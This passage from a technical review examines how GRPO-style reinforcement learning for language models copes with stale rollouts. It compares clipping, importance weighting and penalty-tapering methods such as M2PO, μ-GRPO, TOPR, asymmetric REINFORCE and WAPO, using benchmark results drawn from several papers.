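At the best policy all the $a_i$ are equal, so a natural loss is the sum of $(a_i-a_j)^2$ over all pairs. This is also REBEL's loss. The new step is to take just one gradient step from $\pi_\theta=\pi_t$. At that point every log-ratio is zero and $a_i$ is simply $R_i$, so the gradient of one pair is

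$$-2\tau\,(R_i-R_j)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j)\big)$$

Adding up the pairs and moving against the gradient gives an update proportional to

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\big(R_i-\bar R\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct rollout beats three others by 1 and each wrong one loses one comparison, which after division by four gives 0.75 and −0.25. Those are the rewards minus their average. The result is exactly group-relative REINFORCE, and no step assumed anything about who wrote the responses.

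The derivation is correct, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title might suggest. After each step the reference becomes the new policy, the log-ratios return to zero, and the restoring term that OAPL relies on never acts. Yao, Chen and colleagues therefore say that the method needs some added restraint on old data, and they show why with a small example. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed sampler picks them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58, so each answer's logit changes in proportion to its frequency times its advantage, which is −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042 respectively. The second answer's logit grows fastest at every step, and the policy converges on that answer although the third has a higher reward.

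A regression with a fixed reference doesn't necessarily find the best answer either. At a temperature of 1, its ideal solution still gives the second answer the highest probability because the sampler wrote it so often. At 0.1, it gives the third answer 55% and the second 45%. But the regression stops at this solution, whereas unrestrained REINFORCE continues until the alternatives have no probability left.

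Yao, Chen and colleagues therefore propose that GRPO still works with moderately old data because clipping restrains the policy, and that the importance ratios contribute almost nothing. The standard explanation is that the ratios correct for the lag and clipping keeps them in bounds. To test their proposal, the researchers removed the ratio as a weight but kept it in the rule that decides which tokens to clip.

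On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and several schedules of lag, the versions with and without importance weights performed almost identically to each other and to GRPO. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the clipping range from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0, still without importance weights, made learning faster while keeping it stable, except in a stress test where all the data came from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate did not produce the same gain, so bigger steps alone don't explain the improvement. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools.

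The collapse without clipping is strong evidence that limiting policy updates matters. The evidence against importance weights is narrower, because the weights have little effect under tight clipping. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, most tokens that still have a gradient have weights near 1. The team also removed the weights from GSPO while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, and again saw almost no change. But the clipping limits there were 0.0006 below 1 and 0.0008 above it, so nearly all the removed weights were within 0.1% of 1.

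The finding also concerns lag, not numerical mismatch. Zheng and colleagues saw rapid collapse when they removed the mismatch correction from a run with an FP8 sampler and zero lag. The two results don't conflict, since clipping on the lag factor can't detect an error present before the first update.

On this view, several methods with different derivations amount to REINFORCE plus a restraint on the policy. Expanding the square in Kimi's objective gives the group-relative REINFORCE loss plus a penalty on the squared log-ratio. Asymmetric REINFORCE lowers the baseline, which pulls the policy towards imitating the old responses. Yao, Chen and colleagues validated both methods under delayed feedback and infrequent synchronisation. They offer no guarantee that any of these methods converges, and their old data always came from earlier versions of the same model. Ritter and colleagues would replace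 the clip with a penalty, while Yao, Chen and colleagues would loosen it, but both groups treat restraining the policy as more important than keeping the data fresh.

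## Whether old data teaches less or only destabilises

If restraining the policy matters more than keeping the data fresh, GRPO may do poorly on old rollouts because of how it handles them. Alternatively, old rollouts may carry less information, because a weaker model generated them and the current model has since changed. A better update rule could fix the first problem but not the second, which would require fresher rollouts.

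Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) tried to separate the two possibilities in *Prosperity Before Collapse*. (This is a different team from Zheng and colleagues at Qwen.) They stored each batch of rollouts and trained on it once, 256 updates later. For the first 256 updates, when no rollouts were old enough, they used rollouts from the starting model, with new problems each time. Repeating one batch instead could have skewed the result. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a test of stale data in which the software mistakenly reused its first batch for 33 updates. The reward under truncated importance sampling later fell to zero, but the same method learned steadily once every update had a new batch.

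With the usual clipping range, GRPO did worse as its data got older. Across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, a lag of 256 updates lowered its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks by 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points. When the team removed the clipping but kept the old data, accuracy rose well above that of the clipped run, at times matching a run on fresh data, and then collapsed.

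Both runs trained on equally old data, so the early gap between them must come from clipping. This is strong evidence that old rollouts contain useful information that clipped GRPO does not extract. It is weaker evidence that they contain as much useful information as fresh rollouts, because removing the clip also lets the policy change faster, and the run on fresh data was still clipped.

### Why clipping discards useful tokens

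Clipping in these runs compares the current policy with the one that generated the data. An upper limit of 1.2 lets a token's probability rise by 20% within a few updates when the data is fresh, but when the data is 256 updates old, the same limit applies to the total change over all those updates. If the policy has rightly made a good token 30% more likely in that time, the token no longer contributes to the gradient.

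Clipping restricts unlikely tokens most, so it mainly affects positions where the model is uncertain. Zheng, Zhao and Chen examined 90 million training tokens from a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that average entropy was higher for tokens whose ratio was further from 1. The words that GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which tend to begin a new step of reasoning.

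Clipping affected 1.22% of tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model at a lag of 256, compared with 0.05% on fresh data. The higher rate is only about 12 tokens in a 1,000-token response, but those tokens may determine how the solution continues. *BAPO* (2025) also reports that as lag grows, GRPO clips more tokens, entropy falls faster and training becomes less stable.

### M2PO's limit on the spread of ratios

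M2PO, the method that Zheng, Zhao and Chen propose, replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the batch. If $r_i$ is a token's importance ratio, M2PO requires

$$\hat M_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\ln r_i)^2\le 0.04$$

This average is the *second moment* of the log-ratios. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling. Log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, so a simple estimate of KL divergence would miss them, but their squares average 0.25. If the batch's average exceeds the limit, M2PO drops the token with the largest square and recalculates, repeating until the average is within the limit. Like PPO, it considers only tokens whose probability has already moved in the direction the update favours.

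M2PO's limit of 0.04 on the second moment corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.22, close to PPO's usual 1.2, but individual tokens can have much higher ratios. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The second moment is 0.060, and M2PO must drop 18 tokens to bring it below 0.04. PPO would clip all 50. If only 10 tokens had a ratio of 3, M2PO would keep them all. In the 32-billion-parameter run, M2PO dropped 0.06% of tokens, about a twentieth of the share that GRPO clipped.

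The same limit of 0.04 worked for all six models. The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, lag of 256 | M2PO, lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
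| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO trained on old data beat GRPO trained on fresh data (at most three updates old) on five of the six models, which is hard to explain if old data is simply worse. But M2PO was not also run on fresh data, so a better update rule could have made up for harm from the older data. The team also reported each run's best checkpoint, which they chose using the same benchmarks.

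Several methods that work at smaller lags failed at a lag of 256. On the Llama model, CISPO and three others broke down early. GSPO remained stable but lost about as much accuracy as GRPO on most of the models it was tested on. *Stale but Stable* (2026) is more cautious than M2PO. It keeps PPO's usual clipping range for most tokens and tightens it for those whose probabilities have drifted furthest from the sampler's.

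The paper says the unclipped run succeeded early because its gradient is unbiased. But token-level ratios leave out the probability of the preceding tokens, and after 256 updates the policy being trained may begin its answers quite differently from the policy that generated the data. The gradient may therefore be biased.

### Wrong answers with abandoned openings

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced a collapse to this omission. They generated enough rollouts for 1,024 updates at a time, so the lag grew from zero to 1,023 updates before the sampler received new weights. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving at low accuracy. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly at first and then collapsed, much like the unclipped run at a lag of 256.

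Before the collapse, the average importance ratio in worse-than-average responses fell sharply. The policy was repeatedly lowering the probability of the same kinds of wrong answer, and some of their tokens had become extremely unlikely. Tian and colleagues call a token in such a response a *trigger* if its ratio is below 0.0001. They then tested which tokens did the damage by removing different parts of these responses from training:

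- Removing only the triggers did not prevent the collapse.
- Removing the other tokens after the first trigger, while keeping the triggers themselves, did prevent it.
- Removing everything after the first trigger, or the whole response, also worked.

For example, the sampler might have given a token in a wrong answer a probability of 0.2, while the current policy gives it 0.00001. The token's ratio is 0.00005, so its own gradient is tiny. The tokens after it may still have ratios near 1, because both policies would continue similarly from there. GRPO then keeps lowering the probability of these later tokens at nearly full strength, although the current policy is 20,000 times less likely than the sampler to write the earlier token. An exact importance weight would include the earlier token's ratio and nearly eliminate these updates.

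The contrast between the first two tests is good evidence that the later tokens matter more than the triggers. It fits Meituan's experience with numerical mismatch, where the text after a bad token also seemed to cause the harm. However, the successful masks also removed more of the training signal from wrong answers. Removing the same number of random tokens from those answers would show whether position matters. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) offers some support. Its method corrects for the opening directly and beat M2PO by 1.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base in the paper's more off-policy setting.

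The remedy, μ-GRPO, combines the wide clipping range with a veto. If any token in a worse-than-average response has a ratio below 0.0001, the trainer drops the whole response from that update. The veto removed 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. Both parts were necessary. With no upper clipping limit, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 48.0% to 43.6%, even with the veto.

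Training has four stages. In each one, the current model generates all the rollouts for the next 1,024 updates, then the inference engine shuts down and the trainer works through the stored data. The sampler therefore receives new weights four times over 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times for GRPO if it generates new rollouts every four updates. Running only one program at a time also frees memory for larger batches. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total training time.

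| Model | GRPO, new rollouts every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 | Hours, GRPO every 4 and μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 and 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 and 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 and 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 and 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 and 51.3 |

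The paper claims a speedup of around 2 times, but the average over these complete runs is 1.53. Its figure of 2.2 for the DeepSeek model measures how soon μ-GRPO reached GRPO's accuracy. Qwen3-8B, the only model among these runs that trained more than twice as fast, also lost 2.1 points. A coding run lost only 0.7 points, with accuracy falling from 39.3% to 38.6%, while training time fell from 98.9 hours to 45.7.

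### What asynchronous systems gain from lag

μ-GRPO saves time by alternating less often between generation and training. Asynchronous systems run both at once, so no GPU has to wait for the longest response in a batch.

The need to train on old data is greatest for agents. Zheng, Zhao and Chen estimate that one round of software-engineering tasks can take 120 minutes, including the tests that determine the reward, while a policy update can take one minute. The rollouts would then be up to 120 updates old when they arrived, even with no other delay.

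The asynchronous system *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final accuracy. Its samplers switch to new weights partway through a response, and a controller stops issuing new problems if their rollouts would exceed a maximum lag.

Fu and colleagues also changed PPO's objective so that clipping keeps the new policy close to a recent one instead of the old one that generated the data. A separate importance weight accounts for the gap between the recent and old policies. With ordinary PPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% on AIME 2024 at a maximum lag of zero training steps, 23.3% at four and 35.7% at eight. With the new objective, it scored 42.2% at four and 41.0% at eight. Each training step can contain several gradient updates. The same objective was among those that broke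 down on Llama at a lag of 256 updates.

*PipelineRL* sends new weights to the samplers after every update, even in the middle of a response. The beginning of a long response is therefore staler than its end. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measured the effect with the *effective sample size*, the number of fresh samples that would be as useful as a weighted batch of old ones:

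$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, where one had a weight of 101 and the others 0.9, the effective sample size is about 91. PipelineRL had a higher maximum lag than any of the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with eight updates per batch. Maximum lag alone can therefore overstate how off-policy the data is.

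Conventional training of the same 7-billion-parameter model was stable with 32 updates per batch but diverged with 64. PipelineRL reached the same reward as the 32-update run about twice as fast, although Piché and colleagues estimated that run's speed partly from measurements on fewer GPUs.

In the largest of the three studies, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. They adopted PipelineRL with a much smaller maximum lag of eight updates, the best of the settings they tried. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, used the CISPO loss and stayed stable for 7,400 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model. CISPO failed early in the test at a lag of 256, so the lag a system can use in practice depends heavily on the update rule.

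Whether old data destabilises training also depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) updated the sampler every 8, 16 or 32 updates and applied no correction for lag. Two small Llama models stayed stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. This makes sense because the distance between the sampler and the policy being trained depends on the size of the updates as well as their number.

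The threshold isn't universal. The stable conventional run by Piché and colleagues, which used capped importance weights, had a product of $3.2\times10^{-5}$, ten times the level at which the Llama models collapsed. Correction also helped in Pan's runs. When the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% to 74% on GSM8K and then fell below 30% with all three random seeds, while truncated importance sampling ended between 76% and 79%. But those runs lasted only 100 updates, so they ended just after the first refresh.

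### The cost of lag in stable runs

A short run can make a method look more tolerant of lag than it is. At an interval of 16 updates, Song and colleagues cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, which delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 160. Halving the new rate to $10^{-7}$ prevented collapse within the run. A test of only 100 updates would have missed the collapse at $2\times10^{-7}$. M2PO's runs are more convincing because they lasted about 4,000 updates.

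Old data can slow learning or lower final accuracy even in a run that never collapses. Khatri and colleagues separate these effects by fitting a curve to accuracy as compute increases and estimating the ceiling it approaches. Conventional training with several updates per batch and PipelineRL had similar ceilings, but PipelineRL needed less compute to approach its ceiling. The researchers conclude in the main text that the off-policy scheme mostly affects efficiency, but they say in an appendix that it also shifts the ceiling. Their experiments used lags far below 256.

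At large lags, M2PO learns at least slightly more slowly than it does on fresh data. Its 32-billion-parameter run fell behind the fresh run at first, because the starting model generated all the data for the first 256 updates, but it later caught up. OAPL matched DeepCoder despite a lag of about 400 updates, but the effect of that lag is unknown because there was no OAPL run on fresh data for comparison.

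The cleanest evidence on final accuracy comes from Tian and colleagues, who kept μ-GRPO's update rule and the number of updates fixed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and changed how often the model generated new rollouts. Average accuracy was 47.7% with new rollouts every 4 updates, 47.3% at 512, 48.0% at 1,024, 46.1% at 2,048 and 45.7% when the starting model generated all the data. Ordinary GRPO lost 5.5 points when the interval rose from 4 to 1,024 updates. For this model, essentially all of that loss therefore came from the algorithm rather than the age of the data. Beyond 1,024 updates, older data seems to lower accuracy even with μ-GRPO, though a difference of two points could partly be noise. With no new rollouts, μ-GRPO still beat ordinary GRPO with new ones every 1,024 updates by 3.9 points.

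Old rollouts contain fewer correct answers than fresh ones on problems the model has since learned to solve, whatever the update rule. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and give GRPO no gradient. Once the model solves the problem 30% of the time, only 6% of fresh groups contain no correct answer, but a trainer working from old rollouts still gets the earlier groups. Old data should therefore reduce learning most on problems that the model learns to solve during training, and an average over benchmarks could hide that. Breaking the results down by the starting model's success rate on each training problem would show how large this effect is.

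## What wrong answers do in off-policy training

Old rollouts are mostly wrong answers on problems that a model has only recently learned to solve. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from these answers by lowering their probability. This works well with fresh data but is risky with old data, because penalties and rewards have different effects when the policy no longer generates the answers it is training on.

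### Why penalties have no limit

With rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, plain REINFORCE on a fixed set of rollouts tries to increase

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\ln\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\mu(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

A log-probability can't rise above zero, so the first part of the objective has a maximum, which the policy reaches by imitating the sampler's correct answers. The second part can increase without limit, because lowering a wrong answer's probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ improves the objective as much as lowering it from 1 to $10^{-10}$. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that this problem doesn't arise with fresh data, because a policy rarely samples an answer that it has made unlikely. A fixed dataset keeps supplying that answer, so training keeps lowering its probability.

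Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer a probability $p$ of 0.5, set by a single logit, and only this answer has a reward other than zero. Each time the answer appears in the data, REINFORCE lowers the logit by $1-p$ times the learning rate. With fresh data it appears with probability $p$, so the average push is $p(1-p)$. In a fixed dataset where it makes up half the responses, the average push is $0.5(1-p)$. With a learning rate of 1, the two cases develop as follows:

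| Updates so far | Probability, fresh data | Next push, fresh data | Probability, fixed data | Next push, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.011 | $6\times10^{-22}$ | 0.50 |

The push against a wrong answer fades with fresh data as the answer becomes less likely, but with fixed data it doubles and then continues indefinitely. That is harmless here because only one logit moves. In a language model, a wrong answer shares its weights and many of its tokens with correct answers, so the continued push can damage those too.

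Subtracting the group's average reward makes the advantages sum to zero, but this doesn't solve the problem because the loss multiplies each advantage by the response's current log-probability. If the log-probability averages −0.5 per token for a correct answer and −5 for a wrong one, advantages of +1 and −1 contribute terms of magnitude 0.5 and 5. *ASymPO* (2026) attributes instability in asynchronous training that doesn't use the sampler's probabilities to this imbalance.

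As a token becomes unlikely, GRPO's importance ratio and clipping weaken or stop the penalty on it. But GRPO can still penalise the text that follows an opening the policy no longer produces, and Tian and colleagues found that these penalties are the harmful ones.

### Tapering the penalties

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, weakens the penalty on a wrong answer as the answer becomes less likely:

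$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)R(y)\nabla\ln\pi(y)+\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\mu(y)\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},1\Big)R(y)\nabla\ln\pi(y)$$

Correct answers always have a weight of 1, as in supervised training. The weight of a wrong answer is the importance ratio of the whole response, capped at 1. In the example above, this weight is $p/0.5$, so the average push becomes $0.5\times(p/0.5)\times(1-p)=p(1-p)$, the same as with fresh data.

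This also bounds the objective. Once a wrong answer is less likely than it was under the sampler, its contribution depends on $-\pi(y)$ instead of $-\ln\pi(y)$, and $-\pi(y)$ can't rise above zero. For the bound to hold, the weight must be able to fall to zero. If it never fell below 0.1, the update on wrong answers would eventually become the plain REINFORCE update scaled by 0.1.

Correct answers are deliberately treated differently because a full importance weight would nearly eliminate the gradient of those the policy rarely writes, which are among the answers it most needs to learn. When Le Roux and colleagues capped the ratio at 1 for both correct and wrong answers, training peaked slightly higher but did worse on data with few correct answers.

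They tested TOPR with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. The starting model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and each method made one pass through this fixed dataset with no KL penalty:

- Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the required phrase introducing the final answer.
- PPO soon stopped improving, because most of the data had moved outside its clipping range.
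- Training on correct answers alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR.
- TOPR kept improving, and gained most on problems that the model had rarely or never solved.

The comparison with training on correct answers alone is good evidence that a model can learn from old wrong answers. Part of what it learned was formatting, though, since TOPR was the only method examined that greatly reduced the number of solutions without the required phrase. A short round of supervised training might have achieved that with less compute.

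TOPR works best when wrong answers have more total weight than correct ones. Le Roux and colleagues varied the balance by changing the baseline. If half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.8 gives correct answers an advantage of 0.2 and wrong ones −1.8, so correct answers have 10% of the total weight. Accuracy peaked when this share was between 10% and 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the answers in the dataset were correct. In another experiment, they kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The extra wrong answers may not explain the whole gain, because this method also stops easy problems from supplying most of the correct answers.

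TOPR may be harder to use with long reasoning. The solutions in these tests had at most 512 tokens, and the ratio of a whole response tends to shrink with length even when the model weights are identical. In the Thinking Machines run described earlier, TOPR would give a typical wrong answer of 4,096 tokens a weight of about 1/60 before any lag built up.

### Lowering the baseline

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025, NeurIPS) presents a remedy that doesn't need the sampler's probabilities. The advantage is the reward minus an adjustable baseline $V$. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 means learning only from correct answers, and a baseline of 1 means learning only from wrong ones. The baseline doesn't change the average update with fresh data, but with old data it determines which policy training produces.

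Their theorem covers a policy with a separate logit for every answer, trained on data from a fixed sampler $\mu$ with average reward $V^\mu$. If $V<V^\mu$, the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(R(y)-V)-\tau,\,0\big)}{V^\mu-V}$$

where $\tau$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is at least as good as the sampler, and the lower the baseline, the more answers it retains. When $V$ reaches $V^\mu$, the policy suddenly narrows, usually to a single answer. Above $V^\mu$, the result depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the sampler.

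In the earlier example, three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampler picks them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. A baseline of 0.5 is low enough to guarantee improvement, but the policy still converges on the second answer and stops producing the third, which is better. The policy keeps the third answer only if the baseline is below 0.4. At 0.3, it picks the second answer 91% of the time and the third 9%. If the sampler then copies the policy and the process repeats, the third answer overtakes the second after seven more rounds. A baseline that is too low slows this process.

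Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. They updated the sampler every 250 steps. The baseline was the group's average reward plus an offset. Training was stable with negative offsets, and accuracy on the training problems generally improved as the offset approached zero. Training collapsed with offsets of zero or more, and larger offsets made it collapse sooner. When they repeated the test on Llama, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed and all seven with −0.1 remained stable.

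That is strong evidence that a small change in the baseline matters when the update interval is long, but the cause is less clear. An offset of −0.1 adds 0.1 to every advantage, including those of wrong answers. Yao and colleagues and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that this is the same as adding supervised training on all the sampler's responses. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each has an advantage of +0.1, and the update makes each of them more likely. The runs may therefore have been stable because the penalties were weaker or because the policy stayed closer to the sampler.

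Le Roux and colleagues argue that lowering the baseline guarantees stability only when the baseline reaches the lowest reward, where no answer is penalised. With an offset of −0.1, most wrong answers in mixed groups still have negative advantages, so the objective still has no maximum. In Arnal and colleagues' theorem, the probabilities settle even though some logits keep growing. A network with shared weights has no such guarantee, so runs that are stable with updates every 250 steps could still fail with longer intervals. Marek and Ryabinin's offline runs were stable only without negative rewards, which is consistent with this concern.

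The two papers also seem to recommend opposite baselines. Subtracting the average reward gives correct and wrong answers equal total weight. Asymmetric REINFORCE needs correct answers to have more than half of the weight, while TOPR did best when they had 10% to 20%. This is probably because TOPR's penalties fade as answers become unlikely, so they can start out stronger.

Arnal and colleagues also report faster learning and higher final accuracy than with GRPO, though they call for further tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* provides an outside comparison. In one off-policy setting, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored much higher on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but lower on three of the four sets of harder competition problems.

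### Dropping wrong answers altogether

The team that built the entropy filter described earlier went further in June 2026. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, removed the penalties completely. They began by studying how an update on one token changes the probabilities of the others. If the model samples token $s$ with advantage $A$, the probability of any other token $i$ changes by about

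$$\Delta p_i=\eta A\,p_i\,(C-p_s-p_i),\qquad C=\sum_j p_j^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They call the sampled token a *peak* if its probability is at least $C$ and a *valley* if it is lower. Rewarding a valley token can also raise the probability of other unlikely tokens. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $C$ is 0.54, and rewarding the third token raises the second by $0.048\eta$ at the expense of the first.

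The team trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on mathematical problems using only one kind of update at a time:

| Sampled token | Advantage | Usual effect on entropy | Result of training on these updates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Positive | Falls | Stable, but soon stops improving |
| Valley | Positive | Rises | Collapses as text becomes random |
| Peak | Negative | Rises | Collapses as text becomes random |
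| Valley | Negative | Falls | Improves early, then collapses into repetitive text |

Training on all the positive advantages together matched DAPO, probably because the two kinds of positive update have opposite effects on entropy. When trained on all the negative ones, the model learned quickly, but training later collapsed. Removing only some of the penalties can also destabilize training. In one DAPO run, tighter clipping removed many penalties on unlikely tokens, and training collapsed instead of becoming more stable.

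These results led to Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which computes advantages from the whole group, as GRPO does, but updates only on answers with positive advantages. Wrong answers still affect the baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the average on-policy update for a problem with success rate $q$ is $(1-q)\nabla q$. This update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient but shrinks as $q$ approaches 1.

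This shrinking factor may explain why WAPO did better than simpler ways of training on correct answers. One of these, RAFT++, ended up with very short answers, which the team attributes to dividing by response length. The factor should also limit the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe, which made rewards of 1 and 0 the least stable scheme in their online runs. At a success rate of 90%, the average advantage in WAPO is 0.09, compared with an average reward of 0.9 when rewards are 1 and 0. YSS and colleagues didn't test WAPO under severe mismatch.

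The experiments compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and four datasets. WAPO remained stable in all 12 settings over 600 steps. Its clearest gains were on questions that required several searches, where DAPO collapsed in four of six runs. GRPO and GSPO were mostly stable on these questions but often stopped improving early. On OTT-QA, the harder of the two search datasets, WAPO beat the next best stable method by 9.9% with Qwen3-4B and 3.2% with Gemma 3.

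GRPO collapsed in one of its six mathematics runs, which trained Gemma 3 on NuminaMath-LEAN. In the other runs, WAPO mostly matched GRPO or did slightly worse. On AIME 2025, which tested how well the models trained on NuminaMath-LEAN generalise, Qwen3-4B scored 45.1% with GRPO and less than 39% with WAPO. With 16 attempts per problem, it scored 68.4% with GRPO and 71.5% with WAPO.

WAPO is therefore a good way to avoid collapse, but there is little evidence that it improves a run that is already stable. The comparison also provides little evidence about very old data, because each batch of rollouts was used for about four updates. GRPO's clipping parameter was 9 instead of the usual 0.2, so its lower limit never applied and nothing clipped the penalties. YSS and colleagues chose this setting because GRPO performed best with it, but tighter clipping might have prevented the collapse.

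### What fresh wrong answers teach

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained only on wrong answers, the reverse of WAPO. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who built Unimatch.) The current model generated each batch of rollouts, and the trainer then made several clipped updates on that batch. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a problem in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

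| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

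Training on wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without reducing the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Training on correct answers alone reduced that range. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, but the results on MATH show the same pattern.

A penalty moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. It gives no direct information about the right answer, so it can lead to a better solution only if the model already has good alternatives. The tests used only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning.

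Training on wrong answers alone, even nearly fresh ones, made performance decline after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues saw no such decline when they included correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also concludes that training needs both kinds. In its experiments, training on correct answers alone lowered entropy and shortened responses, while training on wrong answers alone kept entropy higher and led to longer responses.

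*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a policy learns more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong answers. A wrong answer from another model can therefore be useful if it resembles a mistake the policy might make. Wrong answers in old rollouts become less useful as the policy stops making those mistakes.

### When to keep, weaken or drop wrong answers

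Wrong answers should keep their full weight while the current policy is still likely to write them, and they can even outweigh correct ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, Zhu and colleagues' weighting gives correct answers 19% of the total weight, within the 10% to 20% range that worked best for TOPR. Both methods use importance ratios that weaken the penalty as the wrong answer or token becomes less likely.

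Lag also removes a safeguard that protects confident tokens from penalties. Zhu and colleagues note that a penalty barely affects tokens the model is confident about, because the push is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.95, that factor is only 0.05. If the probability has fallen to 0.4 by the time the model trains on the old sample, the factor is 0.6, or 0.25 after importance weighting. Qi and colleagues stabilised a run by blocking penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen this far.

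If the data are old and the sampler's probabilities are available, tapering is the best-supported choice, because it beat both full penalties and no penalties in the same experiment. For long responses, where the whole-response ratio may be close to zero, a mask based on the average ratio per token is more practical. DeepSeek-V3.2 applies such a mask only to responses with negative advantages, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026).

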